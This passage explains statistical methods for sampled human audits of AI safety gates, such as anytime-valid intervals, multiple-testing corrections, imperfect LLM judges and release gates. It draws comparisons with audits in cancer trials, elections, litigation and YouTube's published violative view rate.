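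Ordinary confidence intervals become much less reliable when an audit recalculates them thousands of times. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes each, recalculating a 95% interval after every episode. Ordinary Wald intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits, while intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%.

Such a series of intervals is a *confidence sequence*. It is *anytime-valid*, meaning that evaluators can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time without raising the chance of error above the stated level. One way to construct it is to bet separately against each possible unsafe rate. For each rate, the bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each label, stakes some of it at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If the bets are fair, the chance that the money ever reaches 20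 units is at most 1 in 20, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. The 95% interval contains every rate against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 units.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, simulated 10,000 items with about 2,000 human labels. Their ordinary interval, calculated once at the end, averaged 3.4 percentage points wide. The confidence sequence was about 5.4 points wide at the end.

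For each new item, the method uses the judges' scores and earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the human verdict is. It uses that prediction to set the chance that a person labels the item, never below a fixed minimum. *Empirical likelihood* then combines the results by reweighting the data so that the labelled items match all items on the judges' outputs. As with ordinary weighting, the intervals remain valid even if the judges are biased or make the same mistakes.

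In the simulation, Gao and colleagues needed 620 human labels on average to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 734 for the best competing method. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, they needed about 870 instead of 1,100. A simpler approach, sending people the items on which the judges disagreed, did markedly worse than choosing items uniformly, so disputed outputs aren't necessarily the best ones for people to read. The size of the reduction in labels may not carry over to rare harm, because half of the human labels in the simulation were positive. An interval 10 points wide is also too wide to be useful for a limit of 3.5%.

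Not every anytime-valid interval suits rare harm. The one in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* extends

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) ÷ 2n]

on either side of the observed rate, where n is the number of labels and δ is the allowed chance of error. With 600 labels and δ at 5%, this is 7.1 percentage points, the same for an observed miss rate of 0.5% as for one of 50%. To pass the invented model this way, people would need about 78,000 labels from a stratum of 9,600 outputs. Betting methods can do much better because they adapt to how little the labels vary.

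Choosing outputs by their scores can also slow down a sequential test. Zhou and colleagues show this for Neyman allocation, which gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of labels. It seldom samples prompts on which the judge is confident, so an unexpected label on one of them would have a very large weight. The bettor has to keep every bet small enough to withstand such a label, even if none appears. In their experiments, Neyman allocation required more labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection, in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

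Ameur and colleagues' guarantee excludes draws without replacement from a small fixed set, which is how the invented audit samples. *CELEUS* (2026) covers this case. Like AIPW, it combines predictions with weighted corrections, but it updates the result after every label. In its experiments, it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labels than the methods it was compared with.

*CELEUS* also makes a separate allowance for the gap between the existing outputs and the model's long-run behaviour. With half of a 5% error budget assigned to this gap, the allowance for 10,000 outputs is about 1.5 percentage points in each direction. The invented model could then never pass at 3.5%, even if people read every output, because 2.88% plus 1.5 points is about 4.4%. The allowance is this wide largely because it comes from a general inequality that ignores how rare harm is. A binomial calculation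 for a fully labelled set of 10,000 independent outputs would add only about 0.35 points. A developer who wants a guarantee about future outputs should therefore check which formula a method uses before using it to set a pass/fail rule.

Most safety audits can avoid anytime-valid methods by planning one or two extra looks at the results. For example, the evaluators could pass the model after 600 labels if they found at most one miss, and otherwise read 800 more and pass it if they found at most nine misses in total. A model at the limit would have about a 0.7% chance of passing at the first look and 3.1% at the second, for a total of at most 3.8%. The invented model would still have about an 85% chance of passing, and in about 19% of audits people could stop after 600 labels. The wider intervals of anytime-valid methods are worth accepting when outputs arrive continuously or nobody can say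 in advance when the audit will end.

### Several harms and several candidates

Developers often set separate limits for different harms, such as weapons, self-harm and fraud. Whether they need to correct for multiple tests depends on how they combine the results.

If the model must pass in every category, each test can use the full 5% level. Suppose the model is over the limit for fraud and fine elsewhere. It can be wrongly released only if it passes the fraud test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however many other tests there are. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) combines it with betting to certify that a particular answer is a model's most common one, which requires the answer to be more common than every rival.

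Requiring a pass in every category makes false fails more common. If a safe model has an 85% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only about a 52% chance of passing all four. The remedy is to read more outputs, because raising each test's error level would allow more false passes. Even then, an audit may be unable to show that a model meets a very low limit. If people read 1,400 unflagged outputs and find no misses in a category, up to 19 could remain among the 9,600, so no model can pass a limit below about 0.2%. A rate limit is the wrong rule for harms severe enough to need a limit that low.

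A correction is necessary when passing one of several tests is enough. If a developer tests ten candidate models and releases any that pass, and all ten are exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error level by the number of tests, so each candidate must pass at 0.5%. With 1,400 unflagged labels per candidate, this lowers the maximum number of misses allowed from nine to six, and the invented model's chance of passing falls from 85% to 44%. Ameur and colleagues use the same division to make confidence sequences hold for several agents at once.

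Bonferroni is also the right correction when a model fails if any one category is proven to exceed its limit. Without it, testing each of 20 independent categories at the 5% level could wrongly fail the model up to 64% of the time if all 20 are just below their limits.

### Certifying with an imperfect judge

Feng and colleagues propose a gate in which the judge labels a large set of outputs and people label only a small random set, to measure the judge's error rates. They convert the limit on the true unsafe rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate. If L is the original limit, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the new limit is

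f + (s − f) × L

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction in reverse. For the invented judge, with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.65%, a limit of 3.5% corresponds to a flag rate of about 4.5%. The judge flagged 4.0%, which is below that rate and so appears to pass.

But the evaluators know the judge's error rates only approximately, so Feng and colleagues lower the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in both error rates and the flag rate. If people had labelled a simple random sample of 1,000 outputs and found about 29 unsafe, the limit would fall to about 3.7%, and the model would not pass.

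The judge doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, their test has more power than using the human labels alone only if

(s − f)² > [L² × s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] ÷ [θ(1 − θ)]

where θ is the true unsafe rate. For the invented judge, the left side is 0.67 and the right side 0.77, so the developer would do slightly better to ignore the judge and test the 1,000 human labels directly. The false-positive rate is to blame. When harm is rare, f has to be well below the unsafe rate itself, and here it would have to be under about 1.4%. The same judge is very useful in the two-phase audit, because people read everything it flags and correct its false alarms.

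In Feng and colleagues' experiments, which included toxic comments and answers from a chat model, the method often had more statistical power than direct human labelling when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually had even more. They accept the loss of power because their method shows how the judge's error rates affect the result, which can help evaluators choose a judge. They warn that using the same human labels to choose a judge and calibrate the test increases false passes unless evaluators apply a correction such as Bonferroni.

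Feng and colleagues say their guarantee against false passes holds in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It puts the chance of a false pass at the chosen level plus an error term, which shrinks as people label more safe and more unsafe outputs. With only 29 unsafe labels, that term may not be negligible. If the judge catches every unsafe output in the human-labelled set, the formula also sets the judge's sensitivity at exactly 100% with no uncertainty, a fault it shares with the Wald interval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy. The main simulations they plot used a limit of 25%, far from the rates in most safety audits.

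### Release, block or escalate

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a gate for updates to models that serve the public. The gate is meant to catch updates that improve the overall safety score but bring back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. Both versions answer the same fixed set of safety prompts, a declared judge or set of judges labels the answers, and an exact paired test compares the two versions. The gate then returns RELEASE, BLOCK or ESCALATE.

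An exact paired test usually uses only the prompts on which one version fails and the other does not. If the versions are equally safe, either is equally likely to be the one that fails on each such prompt, as in a fair coin toss. If the new version failed on 15 of 20 such prompts, the test would reject equal safety at the 5% level, since a fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only about 2% of the time.

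Han and colleagues applied the gate to 10 pairs of models with 12 judges, and it rejected in 56 of the 120 combinations. The exact test and another paired test agreed in 95 of 96 comparisons, but changing the judge could change the decision. For one pair of models, none of the 12 judges led to a block, while for another, 11 did. A developer who could choose the judge after seeing the results could often determine the decision.

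Agreement among statistical tests is weak evidence that the gate is right, because the tests all use the same judge's labels. Han and colleagues had five annotators label 300 cases without seeing information that could sway them, and the annotators agreed well (kappa 0.82). Their audit showed that some judges were stable but uninformative. For example, a judge that never flagged anything would never block an update.

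A judge can also be much less informative about one version than about the version before it. The invented judge catches 83% of model A's unsafe outputs but 55% of model B's, so a paired gate that relied on its labels would count some of the judge's extra misses on model B as an improvement in safety.

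## Where do sampled audits already decide outcomes?

A gate that relies on the judge's labels can pass a model whose harmful outputs the judge misses. A human audit prevents this only if its result can change the decision. Cancer researchers, election officials and courts have had to decide what a sampled human review may change. Online platforms use similar samples to publish a rate.

| Field | What is in the sample | Who reviews it | What the result can change |
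|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer trials | Patients whose scans the hospital doctors have already read | Outside radiologists who don't know the treatment | They may have to read every patient's scans |
| Elections, with a risk-limiting audit | Ballots on paper | Election auditors | A full hand count may replace the reported outcome |
| Lawsuits | Documents that a search set aside | The side that ran the search | That side hands over what it finds, and both sides discuss the search again |
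| YouTube | Views of videos | Trained raters | The published rate |

### Cancer trials

Many trials of cancer drugs measure *progression-free survival*, the time from a patient's random assignment to a treatment until the tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Doctors at each hospital assess tumour growth from scans. In an *open-label* trial, they know who is getting the new drug and may unintentionally be slower to report growth in those patients. *Blinded independent central review* guards against this by having outside radiologists read the same scans without knowing the treatment. The hospital doctors correspond to the judge, and the radiologists to the people who check it.

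In *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018), the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that central reviewers should generally verify tumour measurements if a trial's main result depends on them. The reviewers may instead check a random sample of patients if the company running the trial has written a detailed plan in advance, including how it will detect bias. If the audit cannot exclude bias, the reviewers have to read every scan. The FDA adds that central review may be unnecessary if the trial was blinded, or if it was large and the drug's effect was clear.

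Under this rule, the company doesn't get the benefit of the doubt when the sample is too small to decide the audit. Similarly, a safety gate that treats a model as unsafe by default doesn't pass the model just because evidence is lacking. The guidance is not legally binding, but the company needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug, and the FDA asks companies to consult it before choosing an audit over a full review.

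Statisticians have proposed two ways to run the audit. *An audit strategy for progression-free survival* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2011) describes one for trials in which the hospital readings already show a benefit. Radiologists centrally review the scans of a random sample of patients, and the analysis estimates the *hazard ratio* that a full central review would have given. The hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the new drug get worse or die, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favours the drug. The estimate combines the hospital readings of every patient with the central readings of the sample, much as AIPW combines predictions with human labels. The audit confirms the benefit if the upper confidence limit for the hazard ratio is low enough.

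The other method looks for bias by comparing how often the two sets of readers disagree in each treatment group. Dodd's slides, *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, describe a comparison of both methods on 26 completed trials. In one trial, of treatment for carcinoid tumours, the disagreement rates consistently failed to show bias when they should have. Estimating the outcome itself seems safer, since a disagreement rate is only an indirect sign that the outcome is wrong.

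The savings from sampling depend on the size of the trial. *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2013) applied its method to five trials. In one large trial, 28% of the data was enough, but the others needed between 57% and all of it. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues) also starts with a sample and moves to a full review if the detected bias passes a preset threshold.

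In July 2012 the FDA's advisers on cancer drugs discussed whether to adopt such audits. According to Dodd, all of them thought audits worth considering, but they wanted to keep the "threat" of a full review because the prospect of an audit helps to prevent bias. They also thought the methods weren't yet ready to recommend.

Some researchers think central review rarely matters. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), who worked for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, found in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)* that hospital and central readings led to the same statistical conclusion about progression in 40 of 46 comparisons, or 87%. They suggest using central review as a secondary analysis where it is needed at all. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, which covers 12 trials, also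 found that the choice of readers rarely changed a conclusion.

The 87% understates the importance of central review because it includes the 23 comparisons in which both sets of readings showed no significant benefit. Regulators care mainly about the positive results, just as people running a safety gate care mainly about the models that look safe. The hospital readings showed a significant benefit in 22 comparisons, and central review did not confirm 5 of those, or 23%. Those five hospital results were not necessarily all biased, since a small difference can move a borderline result across the significance threshold, and the central hazard ratios were on average only 4.4% higher than the hospital ones.

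A review can also cover nearly every patient and still be a supplementary check. In ICON6, a trial of an ovarian cancer drug, radiologists reviewed scans from 96% of the patients, but *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes this review as a sensitivity analysis of the main result. A random sample of a quarter of the patients would have had more influence on the outcome if a failed audit had forced a full review. *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review (BICR)*, a study of blood cancer trials, recommends sample audits but would treat even the full review that follows a failed audit as supplementary. Under this rule, which is weaker than the FDA's, a company could fail the audit and keep its original result.

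Central review has its own bias. When a hospital doctor reports that a tumour has grown, the patient often stops the treatment and the scans stop too. A radiologist who disagrees with the doctor can't tell when the tumour did grow, because there are no later scans. Blinding the radiologist to the doctor's verdict doesn't replace the missing scans. The FDA raised a problem of this kind with the lung cancer drug sotorasib. According to *Experts recommend increased visibility*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the hospital doctors' readings favoured the drug, and the central review was also affected because patients switched treatment early based on those readings. A safety audit would have the same problem if the judge's flag cut off a conversation before the model had finished its answer.

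### Elections

A *risk-limiting audit* checks whether voting machines reported the right winner. Auditors draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 10%, a wrong outcome has at least a 90% chance of being corrected, whether a software bug or fraud caused it. Colorado began using these audits statewide in 2017.

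In one version, the auditors need to know only the reported winner and margin. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. The auditors start with a score of 1, then multiply it by 1.18 for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.82 for each one for anyone else. These factors are twice 59% and twice 41%, which leaves a tolerance of one percentage point. If the score rises above 9.9, the audit stops and the outcome stands. If it falls below 0.011, officials count every ballot.

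As in an anytime-valid interval, the audit's score is the money held by a bettor, who here bets that the winner got a majority. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner are enough to end the audit. On average, the audit takes about 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60% and 3,860 if it is 52%, almost regardless of the size of the electorate.

A second version compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Lindeman and Stark give an example with 10,000 ballots, where the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. If the first 96 ballots show no discrepancies, the audit can stop. One ballot that the machine recorded for the winner but that was really for a loser would add 140 ballots to the required sample. A safety audit of 10,000 outputs needs many more labels, because the judge makes many more mistakes than a voting machine and the margin is smaller. The invented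 model is only 62 outputs under its limit of 350.

Only a full hand count can overturn the election result, so a misleading sample can cause an unnecessary count but can't replace the right winner with the wrong one. This is why Lindeman and Stark can promise that the audit never harms a correct outcome.

Other election checks have no such rule. In California, as Lindeman and Stark describe the law, each county counts the votes in 1% of its precincts by hand. The percentage is the same for every race, although a close race needs a larger sample than a landslide. Suppose machines miscounted the votes in 25 of a county's 500 precincts. A random sample of five precincts would miss all 25 about 77% of the time. Counting whole precincts is also inefficient. Lindeman and Stark note that auditors can learn almost as much from 100 ballots drawn individually as from 100 entire precincts. In *What's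 an RLA*, Lindeman argues that people find samples like California's reassuring without having decided how large the sample must be or what counts as a material error.

Both kinds of check depend on the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody added, removed or altered ballots. They want officials to check the storage of the ballots before anyone draws a sample. Before the audit begins, they also require a complete list of where the ballots are and rules for interpreting unclear marks.

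### Lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. The archives can hold millions of files, so lawyers search them with keywords or software that learns from examples. The *null set* is everything the search leaves out, and *elusion* is the share of the null set that is relevant. An *elusion test* estimates that share from a random sample. In a safety audit, the null set corresponds to the unflagged outputs and elusion to the miss rate.

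In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a drug company should run such a test after a keyword search. The company wanted to discuss further searches only if the plaintiffs had reason to believe that documents were missing. The plaintiffs would have had trouble finding a reason because they couldn't see the null set, so they proposed a random sample instead. The court found this reasonable, and noted that the company had called the test expensive without giving evidence of the cost. It also acknowledged that a company might resist because the result may be bad and "parties and attorneys would rather not know".

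The plaintiffs proposed a sample with a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. The standard formula gives a sample size of about 2,400 documents, however large the archive is. If the null set held a million documents and none of the 2,400 sampled were relevant, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 1,250 relevant documents.

An elusion test has much weaker consequences than an election audit. The company's own reviewers read the sample and hand over any relevant documents they find. The two sides then discuss whether to change the search terms. No elusion rate counts as a failure, and nothing forces a full review. The test can still lead to a new search, by agreement or by a judge's order.

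Without a limit, lawyers can easily misread the elusion rate, which has to be compared with what the search found. The court's order quotes a 2012 commentary on another case, in which less than 5% of the sampled null set was potentially relevant. The commentary called this a reasonable result because 95% of those documents had been correctly set aside. In the invented safety audit, a miss rate of 5% would mean 480 misses, twice the number of unsafe outputs the judge caught, and a recall of only 33%.

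Reviewers may also have made mistakes on the documents the search did find. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they rejected. Sidley's *A decision from a discovery special master in the US District Court*, a law firm's summary of a 2023 patent case, gives a definition of the null set that includes the rejected documents. According to the text on FindLaw, an order in that case required the company Deal Genius to redo part of its production and then run an elusion test.

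Lawyers have no official standard for validating AI-enabled searches. Grossman wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* in January 2021 that no recognized organization had certified a protocol for doing so. How much each test counts therefore depends on what the two sides agree or what the judge orders.

### YouTube's published rate

YouTube measures the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, which it calls the *violative view rate*. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the company draws a sample of views, sends those videos to human reviewers and combines their decisions into an estimate. Google publishes the rate every quarter to measure its progress on removing such videos. Pinterest's daily measurement relies on a language model's labels instead.

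*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes the sampling. A classifier scores each video by how likely it is to break the rules. YouTube divides views into four strata by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet, and samples the riskier strata more heavily. It adjusts the sample sizes every day based on the rates it found over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests comparing this with a shorter period, because a 90-day average could be slow to reflect a sudden change.

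In the first quarter of 2021 the rate was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett's model of a typical day, with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%, gives a standard error of 0.054 points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the published figure.

The margin covers only sampling error. If raters wrongly called one acceptable video in a thousand violative, those errors would make up about 0.1 of the 0.18 percentage points. Barnett thinks rater errors are unlikely to be common, because raters can consult experienced colleagues and YouTube tests their decisions. But Barnett did not evaluate the quality of the ratings or have access to the underlying data, and Google commissioned and paid for the assessment. The assessment is good evidence that the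 sampling plan is sound, but much weaker evidence that the 0.18% figure is correct.

The rate also depends on YouTube's own rules. Wakabayashi (2021), in the New York Times report *YouTube discloses new Violative View Rate metric*, pointed out that the rate can fall simply because YouTube judges that fewer videos break its rules. No independent auditor checked the data at the time, although YouTube didn't rule out an independent audit.

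The Media Rating Council (2026), an American organization that accredits audience measurements, renewed its accreditation of YouTube's Advertiser Safety Error Rate in May 2026, along with the controls that decide which videos advertisements appear beside. According to Google, an independent auditor checked both against industry guidelines. The accreditation does not cover YouTube's violative view rate, so it is not evidence that the rate has been audited.

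Auditing labels also differs from auditing a company, which means checking whether the company followed its own procedures or the law. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with it. An auditor could confirm, without reading any outputs, that a developer ran its judge, drew 600 unflagged outputs at random and kept all the records. The estimated unsafe rate could still be wrong if the people who labeled the outputs were careless. Even if an audit found every label correct, it wouldn't show whether the developer followed its own rule for acting on the labels.

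The same distinction helps in reading a *system card*, the document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model. A card can establish that human labels decided the release only if it explains how unflagged outputs entered the human sample and which result would have stopped or delayed the model. A statement that outside experts examined the model, or that people checked the judge, is not enough.

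### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI evaluation is to do a full count when a sample is inconclusive. Developers can do this whenever the population is a fixed set of outputs. Suppose the evaluators of the invented model read 1,400 unflagged outputs and pass the model if they find nine misses or fewer, which keeps the chance of a false pass under 5%. If they find more, they read all 9,600 unflagged outputs. A model at or above the limit can then pass only at the first step. If the invented model has 288 unsafe outputs, it will always pass eventually. It has an 85% chance of passing at the first step, so the evaluators would read about 2,600 unflagged outputs on average. Every model gets a decision, and a developer gains nothing by choosing a small first sample.

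The size of the safety sample should also depend on the margin, as it does in a risk-limiting audit. A developer who always reads 600 unflagged outputs ignores the margin, as California does when it audits 1% of precincts. Evaluators also need a complete log of outputs that nobody can edit after the judge has run, just as an election audit needs intact ballots.

Independence is harder to copy. A company testing its own model, like the side that runs the search in a lawsuit, has its own reviewers look for evidence that would hurt it. In a lawsuit, an opponent can object and a judge can order another search, but nobody has those powers over an AI developer unless a law, a contract or the developer's own commitment creates them. Outside readers, like the radiologists in cancer trials, would remove part of the conflict of interest, but they couldn't force a full reading.

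Some of the reassuring evidence from cancer trials doesn't carry over to a gate that compares one model's unsafe rate with a fixed limit. Hospital readings usually agree with central review about a drug's benefit partly because the trial compares two groups. If doctors misread scans equally often in both, much of the error cancels. Trials that measure the share of patients whose tumours shrink, without a comparison group, lack this protection. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* found that hospital doctors overestimated that share in such trials. The gate has no comparison group either, so the judge's errors directly affect the result.

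A full hand count also settles more in an election than a full reading would in a safety audit. Voting is over before the audit starts, and the hand count is legally the outcome. Reading all 10,000 outputs would settle the unsafe rate for only those outputs, and the model will produce more after its release.
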